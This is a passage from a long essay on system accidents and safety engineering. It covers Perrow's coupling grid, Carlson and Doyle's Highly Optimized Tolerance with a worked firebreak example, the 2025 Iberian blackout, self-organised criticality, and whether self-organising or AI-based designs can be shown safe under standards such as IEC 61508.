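Reclassifying safe systems as loosely coupled protects Perrow's theory but may make it impossible to disprove. Perrow raised this problem in a footnote to the grid, where he admitted that he might have judged a system's coupling partly by how often it had accidents. He wrote that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity" without testing new systems and using more rigorous concepts.

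Accident records do not match the grid well. Leveson and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons and airliners are in the most dangerous cell, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. Mining is much lower on the grid and has killed many people. Perrow can answer that his theory concerns only system accidents, and he attributes most mining accidents to single-component failures. But someone then has to decide which accidents count as system accidents, usually after studying how each one happened.

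Perrow's theory is much narrower than its reputation suggests. He excludes the chemical leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. For independent support he cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker, which measured complexity and coupling and supported the theory. This is the right kind of test, though it covers only one industry.

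Leveson and colleagues would classify designs instead of industries. Perrow put space missions in the same category as nuclear plants, but they say that spacecraft engineers prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also reject his premise that safeguards make systems more complex. Redundancy does, but engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, separate two subsystems, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires, and such changes often make a system simpler. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

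Perrow would accept much of this. He also recommends decoupling, and complains that there is no engineering need to store spent fuel on top of a reactor. But he doubts that companies will pay for decoupling. Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, and he expects competition to keep pushing owners towards faster, larger and more tightly coupled systems. On this reading, calling accidents "inevitable" is partly a prediction about what people will choose, which is easier to defend than a claim about what engineers can do.

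How well engineers can predict a system's behaviour is still disputed. The engineering blog Surfing Complexity quotes Leveson's view that engineers can usually predict the emergent behaviour of systems they have designed, and contrasts it with the view that designs are always incomplete and operators must fill the gaps. If Leveson is right, normal accidents should be rare even in complex systems, provided their designers do their job properly.

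### Self-organising designs on the grid

Perrow thought that tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But he also thought that complex interactions require local control, because only people close to a strange combination of failures can understand it. He saw no clear way for one organisation to have both. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the resulting trade-off, in which decentralisation reduces coupling but increases complexity, and centralisation does the opposite.

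If so, replacing a central controller with local rules moves a system down and to the right on the grid. The benefit depends on where the system started. Williams and Yampolskiy's risk table rates both tightly coupled linear systems and loosely coupled complex ones as medium risk, so replacing the first with the second would not improve the rating. A system that was already complex and tightly coupled would improve from catastrophic to medium.

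Perrow was hopeful about loose arrangements of this kind. He contrasted a hard-wired "grid" with a "web" whose links overlap, dissolve and re-form, offering many routes to the same goal. When computers mishandled the date at the start of 2000, the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited the enormous repair effort beforehand, but also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

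Removing the controller does not by itself loosen coupling. If every robot in a closely spaced line brakes when the one ahead brakes, one robot's stop will halt those behind it within seconds. Spacing the robots farther apart would provide slack, with or without a controller.

Local decisions also have to be safe for the rest of the system. Leveson and colleagues explain that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing. This works because there is little other traffic, so an aborted landing is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A self-organising design would need local rules like the carrier's, and its designers would have to know enough about the whole system to tell which rules are safe.

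### Applications to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, judged AI models of the time to be complex but not tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to increase, and it has, now that AI agents routinely work with other models and software. They cite Chernobyl as confirmation of Perrow's theory, although Perrow does not count it as such.

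They add two properties to the grid, availability and incompleteness. Almost anyone can run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor. A model is incomplete because it works only up to a certain accuracy and may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. For a car that takes instructions through a language model, they suggest loosening the coupling with a screen that asks the driver to confirm each operation. That would suit a change of route, but the delay would be dangerous in an emergency stop.

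In Williams and Yampolskiy's procedure, an assessor rates the coupling and complexity around an AI component and looks up the risk on the grid. If the risk is medium or higher, they advise reducing complexity and adding central control. But they also say that central control tightens coupling, so their advice could make a system more tightly coupled as well as less complex. They admit that complexity is ultimately subjective, because a process that baffles a novice may seem simple to an experienced operator.

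One of their trial cases was a robot vacuum cleaner, which they estimated could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. A similar robot later got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed help from paramedics. In a footnote, they concede that this was worse than they had thought possible.

Later research suggests that coupling may be hard to see in a design. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) presents a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Links between automated systems spread faults that would otherwise have stayed isolated. Sometimes the automation's complexity hid these links, and backups that looked separate behaved like a single point of failure. An assessor who scored complexity and coupling separately could therefore give such a system a low score for coupling because it was complex.

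Coupling can also change while the design stays the same. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which people gradually abandon written procedures for more efficient habits of their own. Each group works well until an emergency forces the groups to coordinate closely, which they are no longer prepared to do.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures in November 2026 shows how much depends on what "coupling" means. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, give the causes that each organisation or official stated:

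| Date | Organisation | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools | A latent defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights grounded nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | A software bug |
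| 17 November | Apple | App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A network for classified information | Routine maintenance, according to the agency; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or malicious. Each organisation was coupled, in Perrow's sense, to the people who relied on it, and airlines kept cancelling flights while they recovered from the grounding. But there is no evidence that Microsoft's failure caused JPMorgan's, or that any other failure on the list caused the next. The outages look more like the isolated faults of 2000 than the spreading failures of the AWS outage.

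The NSA's outage suggests a less direct connection. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an alert urged organisations to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had stopped some systems from coming back up as expected, including at the NSA. An alert that leads thousands of organisations to change their systems in the same few weeks is a shared cause, like the one that disabled both coolant pumps in the earlier example. Perrow's grid lists such shared connections under complexity. The alert could also tighten coupling inside each organisation, because engineers who might have tested a patch for a month have less time when attackers are looking for the same flaw.

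Clayton's explanation covers only one of the outages, and the NSA said that the maintenance was scheduled. Microsoft began installing its faulty fix before the October alert, so the alert cannot have prompted the installation. To find out whether hurried patching causes more outages, researchers would need to compare organisations that rushed to install the PHP fixes with similar ones that did not.

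## Robust to expected disturbances, fragile to others

Perrow traces serious accidents to the way a system's parts connect. Another explanation starts from the designers' goals. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle argue that tuning a system to the disturbances its designers expect leaves it exposed to others. They introduced this theory, usually called HOT, in 1999.

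They illustrate it with a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The owner wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. In a large forest planted at random, the best density is about 59% of sites, because above that most trees join up into one cluster that a single spark can destroy.

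A planned forest can be much denser. Lines of empty sites act as firebreaks, and the best plan puts many of them where sparks are common and few where sparks are rare. Carlson and Doyle grew a forest one tree at a time, always adding the tree at the site that most improved the expected number left after a spark. At the forest's best, trees remained on more than 90% of its sites, on average, after a spark.

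The planned forest has two weaknesses that the random one lacks. One tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next compartment. If sparks start to fall evenly over the whole forest, many land in the large compartments that the plan left almost unprotected, and large fires become more common than small ones. In a random forest, a change in where the sparks fall makes no difference on average, because no area was better protected than any other.

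### A worked example

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse a simpler version without the map. Each kind of disturbance i arrives at a rate p(i) and causes a loss l(i) each time. The loss falls as the protection r(i) rises, but the total protection is fixed. The best design minimises the total expected loss, the sum of p(i)·l(i).

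Suppose an owner has 13 kilometres of firebreak to divide among three forests, which lightning sets alight 64, 16 and 1 times a century. In a forest with r kilometres of firebreak, let each fire cause a loss of 1/r, so that doubling the firebreak halves the damage. If the forest has p fires a century, adding a little more firebreak reduces its expected loss at a rate of p/r². If this rate were higher in one forest than in another, the owner would gain by moving some firebreak there. The best split therefore makes the rate equal in all three forests, which means that r is proportional to the square root of p. The square roots of 64, 16 and 1 add up to 13, so the forests get 8, 4 and 1 kilometres of firebreak.

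With this split, the expected loss is 64/8 + 16/4 + 1/1, or 13. An even split gives each forest 4.33 kilometres, and the expected loss is 18.7. If the owner has misjudged the third forest and it catches fire 16 times a century, the expected loss rises to 8 + 4 + 16, or 28, under the tuned design, but only to 22.2 under the even split.

The tuned design tolerates error fairly well, since the even split does better only if the third forest burns more than 8.4 times a century. With the tuned design, the owner also deliberately accepts some severe losses, because each fire in the third forest does eight times as much damage as a fire in the first. An investigator who saw only the aftermath might blame the owner for neglecting that forest, although the tuned design was the best available given what the owner knew.

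A cautious owner can gain some protection, for example by minimising the sum of p(i)·l(i)², which penalises large fires more heavily and makes r proportional to the cube root of p.

| Split of the 13 units | Loss at the expected rates | Loss if the rarest fire comes at rate 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: 8, 4, 1 | 13 | 28 |
| Even: 4.33 each | 18.7 | 22.2 |
| Cautious: 6.9, 4.4, 1.7 | 13.5 | 22.2 |

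The cautious split does as well as the even one when the estimate is wrong, and gives up only half a unit when the estimate is right. The loss is small because, at the optimum, an extra bit of firebreak is worth the same in every forest, so moving a little from one to another makes almost no difference. Carlson and Doyle say that engineers commonly back away from peak performance in this way. The fragility in their theory is therefore worst in designs pushed to peak performance.

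A fourth forest that the owner forgot about gets no firebreak under any of the three splits, even if the owner treats the other forests equally. Tuning makes a design sensitive to wrong estimates, but untuned designs are also vulnerable to disturbances missing from the list.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Carlson and Doyle give electricity grids as one example. They argue that a grid's many connections and protective relays make it robust to most disturbances but can also let a small event grow into a huge failure.

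Spain and Portugal lost power just after 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, in a collapse that took about 90 seconds and affected more than 50 million people. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes it as the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that alternating current moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering it to customers. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A transmission line absorbs more reactive power than it produces when heavily loaded but produces more than it absorbs when lightly loaded, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry little power.

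The trouble began half an hour earlier with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. The first, at 12:03, mainly affected Spain and Portugal, and the second, at 12:19, set Iberia swinging against eastern Europe. Operators responded according to a protocol that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed on. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains why several of their measures raised the voltage:

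- They reconnected ten high-voltage lines to strengthen the network, which left each line carrying less.
- They reduced exports to France, which lightened the load on the lines further.
- They switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

The measures stopped the oscillations. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) estimates that the damping of the first oscillation rose from almost zero to about 6%, and that of the second to about 4%. The voltage was higher afterwards but still within its limits, and the operators had no obvious reason to regret the measures.

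ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence that followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants in Spain reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
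| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding is under way |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the first 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavars of absorption, assuming a typical ratio. The Granada plants were absorbing another 165 megavars when they disconnected. Each loss raised the voltage at the remaining plants, whose relays then disconnected them to protect their equipment.

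Load shedding is a grid's emergency defence against a shortage of generation. A shortage makes the frequency fall, so relays cut off some customers until demand matches supply. The relays in Spain and Portugal did this as designed. But cutting customers off also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves the lines more lightly loaded, and both effects raise the voltage. Bialek lists load shedding among the causes of the further voltage rise that disconnected more plants. According to Power Magazine, the panel concluded that the defence plans mainly addressed frequency problems and could not stop a fast cascade caused by high voltage.

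This part of the failure fits HOT well. The grid had strong automatic protection against the emergency its designers expected, but that protection was useless or harmful in a different one. This was also partly an interaction failure, since the load-shedding relays met their requirements. Many power plants, however, broke the rules. Some had relays that disconnected them at lower voltages than allowed, and several conventional plants contributed less to voltage control than required.

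The rest of the story looks more like neglect than tuning. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, observes that voltage in Spain had repeatedly exceeded its upper limits and disconnected both generators and customers. In the forest model, an optimised design has more protection against frequent disturbances, so an area that burned repeatedly would have firebreaks.

Spain could also have made cheap improvements. It let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, but some plants only had to stay connected up to that voltage, which left no margin. Its operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control the voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until the Spanish cascade was well advanced.

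Albustami and Taha think that nobody could easily have predicted the minute-by-minute sequence of the blackout, but that the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. The control room did have one blind spot, because relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, so a plant can be about to disconnect while the main grid looks normal. At Granada the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts just before the transformer disconnected, well below the Spanish limit.

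WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that it could not explain some of the early disconnections, because the plants' owners had no fault recordings. Some of these disconnections may have had causes unrelated to the voltage.

### Large failures without a designer

Self-organised criticality (SOC) is a rival theory that explains large failures without assuming that anyone has tuned the system. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed it in 1987. The standard illustration is a pile of sand on a table, to which grains are added one at a time. The pile gets steeper until grains begin to slide, and then stays near the slope at which sliding starts. After that, each new grain may move nothing or may set off an avalanche across the whole table. Large avalanches need no special cause, because the same kind of grain starts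 both large and small ones.

In a power grid, for example, demand could grow until lines are close to their limits. A blackout would lead the owners to add capacity, and demand would then grow to use it. The grid would keep returning to near its limits, even though no engineer had chosen to run it there. If the theory of self-organised criticality is right about such systems, a self-organising system does not necessarily degrade gracefully just because it has no central plan.

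The two theories explain large failures differently. In a HOT forest, the worst fires occur where the owner expected few sparks and built few firebreaks, whereas the largest avalanches in a sandpile can start almost anywhere. The 2013 review *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* describes this as the main difference between the theories.

Much of the evidence cannot distinguish highly optimised tolerance (HOT) from self-organised criticality, because both predict that the sizes of failures follow a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the size by ten always divides the number of events at least that large by the same factor. Records of blackouts and wildfires often roughly fit this pattern. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least important feature of HOT and warn against treating it as a sign of criticality.

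Critics have found problems with each theory. A system held exactly at a critical point produces a power law, but *Complex Systems* (2011), a survey of the field, calls this a poor explanation on its own, because natural systems are not normally tuned to such a point. SOC tries to address this by including a process that does the tuning, as the falling sand does. Its supporters must then show that a real grid or forest contains such a process, which they cannot do from a power law in the records.

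*Re-inventing Willis* objects that HOT produces its power law only by assuming others. In the forest example, the assumed relation between protection and loss, l = 1/r, is itself a power law. Carlson and Doyle's partial answer is that this relation comes from geometry, because firebreaks are lines and the land they enclose is an area. They also deliberately chose a pattern of sparks that was far from a power law, and the fires still followed one.

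HOT can also predict more than one power law. For a two-dimensional system such as a forest, one version implies that fires at least ten times as large are about 3 times rarer, and another implies that they are about 32 times rarer. Manning and colleagues show that the first version applies when protection is sparse and the second when it is dense, and they report that the sparse version agrees well with data on wildfires and power outages. This agreement would be stronger evidence for HOT if someone had measured how dense the protection was before choosing the version.

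Carlson and Doyle suggest a better test, which is to rearrange a system slightly or expose it to a new pattern of disturbances. If its behaviour changes radically, the system probably shows highly optimised tolerance (HOT). Nobody can rearrange a national grid, so researchers mostly have to test simulations, which may leave out the detail that matters. Both sides of the dispute may be right, because a grid could have carefully tuned defences and also tend to drift towards its limits.

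The part of HOT that is more useful for judging designs does not depend on the power law. In the forest example, a wrong estimate raised the tuned design's loss from 13 to 28, and would have done so whatever the overall distribution of fires.

### The same trade-off in living things

Doyle does not think this weakness is limited to specified designs, so it may not be a good reason to prefer self-organising ones. In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002), Csete and Doyle argue that organisms and advanced technologies are organised in much the same way, with many layers of feedback that keep them working in an uncertain environment. In both, the complexity is largely hidden in normal operation and becomes obvious in rare cascading failures.

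Evolution can produce the same result without a designer to estimate the rates of disturbances. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biology, explains that a new component may protect an organism in some conditions and make it more vulnerable in others. Natural selection can still favour the component if the conditions it protects against matter more, counting both how often they occur and how much harm they do. This is close to the forest owner's sum of p(i)·l(i), with the rates being those that past generations experienced.

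A cell used to scarce glucose, for example, may die when it suddenly gets plenty. To break down glucose, a cell first uses some ATP, the molecule that carries its energy, and later produces more than it used. When glucose suddenly becomes plentiful, the cell can use ATP faster than it produces it, which may kill the cell. Janulevicius and van Doorn (2021), in *Selection for rapid uptake of scarce or fluctuating resource*, propose that this weakness has persisted through evolution because the same chemistry lets cells take up scarce sugar quickly.

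The immune system is closer to self-organising designs, because it adapts throughout life and no central controller directs it. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* models how it ages. Over the years, memory cells tuned to past infections replace naive cells, which could have responded to new ones. The modelled immune system gets better at fighting common infections and worse at fighting rare ones, even though none of its parts wear out. In real people, ordinary deterioration may also contribute, according to the paper, but the model shows how adaptation alone could produce the fragility that Carlson and Doyle found in a planned forest.

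A broader trade-off has some mathematical support. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) find that large networks with linear dynamics, whose responses are proportional to what drives them, cannot maximise both their robustness to changes in their own connections and their performance at tasks such as transmitting information. The result holds whether the network was engineered or evolved.

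The trade-off is not universal, however. *Performance and robustness analysis reveals phenotypic trade-offs in yeast* reports experiments in which strains with higher yields, of ethanol for instance, were less robust, but faster-growing strains were more robust. The paper suggests this is because evolution has selected for fast growth in many environments but seldom for high yields. The experiments did not compare common disturbances with rare ones, so they are only indirect evidence about HOT. They do suggest that being shaped by a wide range of conditions can make a system broadly robust.

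These cases show that fragility of this kcan arise without a specification, but not that it is as severe in self-organising designs as in specified ones. To compare the two, an engineer would need to know which disturbances shaped each design, how hard its makers optimised it for peak performance, and how well it performs when the disturbances change. The disturbances that shaped a design are easy to overlook when nobody has written them down. For example, someone who chooses the rules for a robot swarm by running thousands of simulations on dry, level ground has tuned the swarm to those conditions just as if a specification had listed them, but a reviewer would have no written assumption to question.

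## The argument against relying on emergent behaviour

The lack of written assumptions is one reason why many engineers distrust self-organising designs. They seldom set out their case in full, but it comes down to five claims:

1. If a failure would be catastrophic, the designers must show that the system is safe before anyone uses it.
2. They can show this by deriving the behaviour of the whole system from its parts, or by testing it.
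3. Nobody can derive emergent behaviour part by part.
4. Tests cover too few of the conditions the system could meet.
5. Designs that rely on emergent behaviour should therefore not carry out safety-critical functions.

The argument against relying on emergent behaviour is about behaviour that designers need from the whole system but have not written into any part, such as a swarm of robots spreading evenly over a search area. It cannot be about all emergent properties, because specified designs have them too, and the argument would then rule out every machine. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, counts safety as an emergent property.

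Safety standards put the burden of proof on the designers. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as the controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. The 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023), a handbook for assessors, rules out any existing software that has no evidence to support its assessment, even if the software has no faults.

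Engineers can work out some properties of a machine from its parts. For example, they can find its weight by weighing the pieces separately and adding up the results. Leveson explains that this method requires each part to behave the same alone as in the machine, with no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. In a self-organising design, the parts constantly respond to one another, so their overall order depends on feedback.

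### The refinement problem

The claim that nobody can derive emergent behaviour part by part draws on work by Polack and Stepney at the University of York. Their paper *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine* (2005) examines whether refinement, a mathematical method for turning a specification into a correct program, could produce a system with emergent properties.

Suppose a specification calls for a guest list, which is a set of names with one operation, adding a name. A programmer decides to store the names in numbered slots in a computer's memory. To connect the two descriptions, the programmer defines a retrieve relation, a rule for reading the set off the stored data. Here the rule is to collect the names and ignore their order. The programmer then proves two things:

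- Empty slots correspond to an empty guest list.
- Storing a name and then reading off the set gives the same result as adding the name to the set directly.

The program will then match the specification after any number of additions. One small proof for each operation is enough, however long the program runs.

Polack and Stepney consider the same method for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. One pattern of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal, so it seems to move across the grid. They specify that gliders should cross a region and that two gliders that meet should leave a single one.

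The programmer now needs an operation on the cells that corresponds to "the glider moves", but the only operation updates whether a cell is on or off, and no cell ever moves. There is no simple retrieve relation between these cells and the moving glider in the specification, so the programmer cannot divide the work into small proofs.

The starting state is also a problem. The guest list can start empty, but an empty Game of Life stays empty. To guarantee a glider, the designer has to place one on the grid with enough clear space around it, and the designer won't find which pattern to use in either the specification or the cell rule. The layout matters too, since Polack and Stepney report that the same rule behaves quite differently on a grid of kite- and dart-shaped tiles. A designer could therefore check every cell against its rule and still not know whether gliders would appear.

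Designers therefore find most such systems by accident or by trial and error, sometimes using a program that breeds and selects rules. That leaves testing as the main evidence, but there are far too many cases to test. A grid of only 20 by 20 cells has 2^400 starting patterns, a number with 121 digits.

### Leveson's advice on nuclear command systems

Leveson applies the caution strictly in her 2019 advice on the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry launch orders. She recommends stripping these systems to their basics, even if they lose some functions, and using hardware instead of software wherever engineers can be more confident in the hardware. She would prohibit "unassurable technologies like AI".

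She notes that these systems have produced a few false alarms in 50 years, none of which led to a loss, and she attributes this mostly to conservative engineering. To prevent accidental detonation, designers relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles. They isolated the critical parts from stray energy, required an arming signal unlike anything that could occur by accident, and designed the weapon to stop working before its protection failed. The record fits her explanation, but luck could also have contributed.

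Leveson objects that nobody can justify enough trust in AI, now or in the foreseeable future. She does not discuss self-organising designs, but her objection would apply equally to a swarm whose behaviour nobody could derive.

### Adaptive techniques in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies the caution more strictly at higher safety levels. It grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, and each level allows about a tenth as many dangerous failures as the one below. Its third part, IEC 61508-3, rates software techniques for each level. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The entry covers only AI that corrects faults. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself during use to work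 around a fault, has the same ratings.

Engineers may still use a technique rated "not recommended" if they justify it, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text. Lundteigen also writes that the standard's 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. That overstates the rating, but AI would be hard to justify because the standard calls for software that is correct to its specification, understandable and predictable. A trained system has only an implicit specification, in its training data, and reviewers cannot check its code in the usual way.

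The restrictions apply to much more than AI. The 61508 Association tells assessors to look for memory and other resources fixed in advance by the designers and, especially at the higher levels, for tasks that run on a predictable schedule. Each restriction reduces the number of situations an analyst has to consider, and also removes some of the freedom a self-organising design would use to adapt.

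A revision is close, but the 2010 ratings still apply. According to IEC, which publishes the standard, voting on one part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. An earlier article from KAN, a German occupational safety body, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, reported that the revision would not deal with AI.

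The draft deals with it by sorting software into three classes, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. Engineers can assess class I software with existing safety standards. Class II software needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, they know of no adequate methods. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I, but it covers class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to ISO/IEC, one part of that specification was still a committee draft in April 2026.

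### Proofs about emergent behaviour

The York result is narrower than the claim it supports. It shows that a designer cannot get from the specification to a glider by small proven steps. But once somebody has found the glider, proving what it does is easy. Working out four generations by hand gives the same shape, moved one cell along the diagonal. The rule is the same everywhere, so the glider will keep moving as long as the space around it is empty.

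More useful systems have proofs too. Suppose three temperature sensors stand in a row, none of which controls the others, and in each round every sensor replaces its value with the average of its own and its immediate neighbours' values.

| Round | Left | Middle | Right | Gap between left and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 28.3 | 35 | 12.5 |
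| 3 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 31.7 | 6.25 |

If the values are L, M and R, the outer sensors move to (L + M)/2 and (M + R)/2. The gap between them halves to (R − L)/2, whatever the value of M. Similar algebra shows that the middle sensor's distance from the midpoint of the other two shrinks to a sixth of what it was. The three values must therefore converge from any starting point, so the proof also addresses the worry that tests cover too few starting states.

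Polack and Stepney themselves expect emergent systems to be easier to design when they settle into the required behaviour from any starting state. They add that a more precise requirement makes this harder. For example, the designer has proved that the sensors will agree, but not that they will agree on the right value. They settle at about 28.6 degrees, although the original readings averaged 30.

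Refinement has worked with a mild form of emergence. Mondex was an electronic purse, a smart card that held money. Its specification treated a payment as a single event, but in practice two cards exchanged several messages and each adjusted its own balance. Stepney and colleagues call the payment a weakly emergent property of the message rules, and report that the protocol was proved correct by refinement. The specification and the protocol both described purses and balances, so a retrieve relation could connect them.

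A cautious engineer can reply that a proof applies only when its assumptions hold. This proof was sound, but it assumed that every sensor followed the rule. If the right-hand sensor sticks at 60, the other two keep averaging until they also read 60, so one broken part corrupts every reading and the system does not degrade gracefully. Designers can include a stuck sensor in the analysis, and model checkers can search small swarms for such cases, but somebody has to think of the fault first. Fault trees for specified designs have the same limitation.

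Simulation does not remove the difficulty, even though a designer can simulate a swarm far more often than anyone could test the real one. Stepney and colleagues simulated artificial blood platelets, tiny robots that would gather into clots to stop bleeding. They warn that checking the simulation does not provide assurance about the real robots, because the physics and chemistry of the bloodstream would affect the robots in ways the simulation leaves out.

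The claim about derivation is therefore too strong. Engineers have no general method for deriving emergent behaviour, so each design needs its own proof, and many designs don't have one.

### Specified software that nobody can derive

Much specified software would fail the same test. According to Leveson, a modern car contains over 100 million lines of code, and engineers now build systems that they cannot test exhaustively and whose harmful behaviour they cannot fully anticipate. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) similarly conclude that complexity is outstripping engineering methods.

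Refinement is also rarer and messier than its reputation suggests. Stepney and colleagues describe it as "more honoured in the breach than the observance", and Polack and Stepney say that in practice it is guesswork guided by experience. Ailane, Knieke and Rausch (2022) observe in *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior?* that real systems always end up with some unspecified behaviour. If engineers accept software with unspecified behaviour in cars, they cannot consistently reject a swarm just because nobody has derived its behaviour.

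Leveson would answer that the software should be simpler. The 61508 Association likewise advises designers to keep the safety-related part of a program as small as practicable and separate from the rest. With that separation, a car's entertainment system can be too complicated to analyse without making the brakes too complicated as well. A small critical part is harder to separate out when the safety function depends on the whole swarm.

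Analysts can also search a specification for problems, even when they cannot derive everything from it. In 2005, shortly before the United States deployed a missile defence system, analysts examined it using Leveson's method. They looked for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, and then for ways those commands could arise. Leveson describes one finding using a fictionalised version of the system. The computer would send a "fire enable" command only if an operator had entered "weapons free" and the system had at least one active track, a detected object that it still treated as current.

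The software could mark a track as inactive after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. An operator could switch off all three options, which would leave old tracks active permanently. If somebody later entered "weapons free" by mistake, the computer would immediately signal the launch station to prepare to fire, even with no missile in the sky and every component working as intended.

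The analysts found this by reading the specification and asking the developers what "active" meant. A swarm or a trained network may have no such word to ask about. But the search did not prove that the missile system had no other faults, so a specification makes faults easier to find without ruling them out.

The five claims leave out another way engineers can show safety. IEC (2000) describes a "safety bag", an independent computer that monitors the main one and prevents unsafe actions, even if it cannot tell whether the actions are correct. Designers can concentrate their proof on the monitor. This would suit a robot that must not hit anyone, because the monitor can stop it. It would not help a rescue swarm that left part of a collapsed building unsearched, because stopping the robots would not find the people inside.

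### The available alternative

Rejecting a risky design improves safety only if people use something safer instead. Leveson's advice on nuclear command meets this condition if she is right that simpler hardware can do the job and that AI is almost never needed there. A mistake there could also start a war, and there might be no chance to learn from it.

Artificial platelets could be a different case. If a patient were bleeding to death and existing treatments had failed, doctors would be choosing between a poorly understood treatment and near-certain death. They might reasonably accept much weaker evidence than a nuclear commander should. They would still need to know whether the platelets could cause clots elsewhere, particularly before giving them to patients who had other options.

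A supporter of the original argument can accept all this and still insist on evidence first. McDermid and colleagues report that some industries have achieved sustained reductions in accidents and deaths through long-term management and governance. In such an industry, the alternative to a new design is already very safe, so little is lost by rejecting the new one.

Designers can also collect evidence in less dangerous work. IEC 61508 allows engineers to rely on past use if the software ran under similar conditions and they kept good records of its faults. This is harder for a system that changes itself. Lundteigen notes that even an ordinary software upgrade can invalidate past data, and an adaptive system may in effect upgrade itself every day.

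### "Unsafe" and "not shown to be safe"

The argument's premises are all about what engineers can show, not how often self-organising designs fail. It therefore establishes at most that many of these designs have not been shown to be safe, which is different from establishing that they are unsafe.

Suppose a plant owner is choosing between two shutdown systems. There is good evidence that the specified system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence for the self-organising system supports only a rate below 1 in 100, though its true rate, which nobody knows, is 1 in 100,000. The owner should choose the specified system even though the self-organising one is probably safer in this case, because the owner can't tell it from a similar design that fails once in 150 demands.

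This reasoning depends on having better evidence for the specified system. If the evidence showed only that each system had a rate below 1 in 100, the specification alone would give the owner no reason to prefer the specified system.

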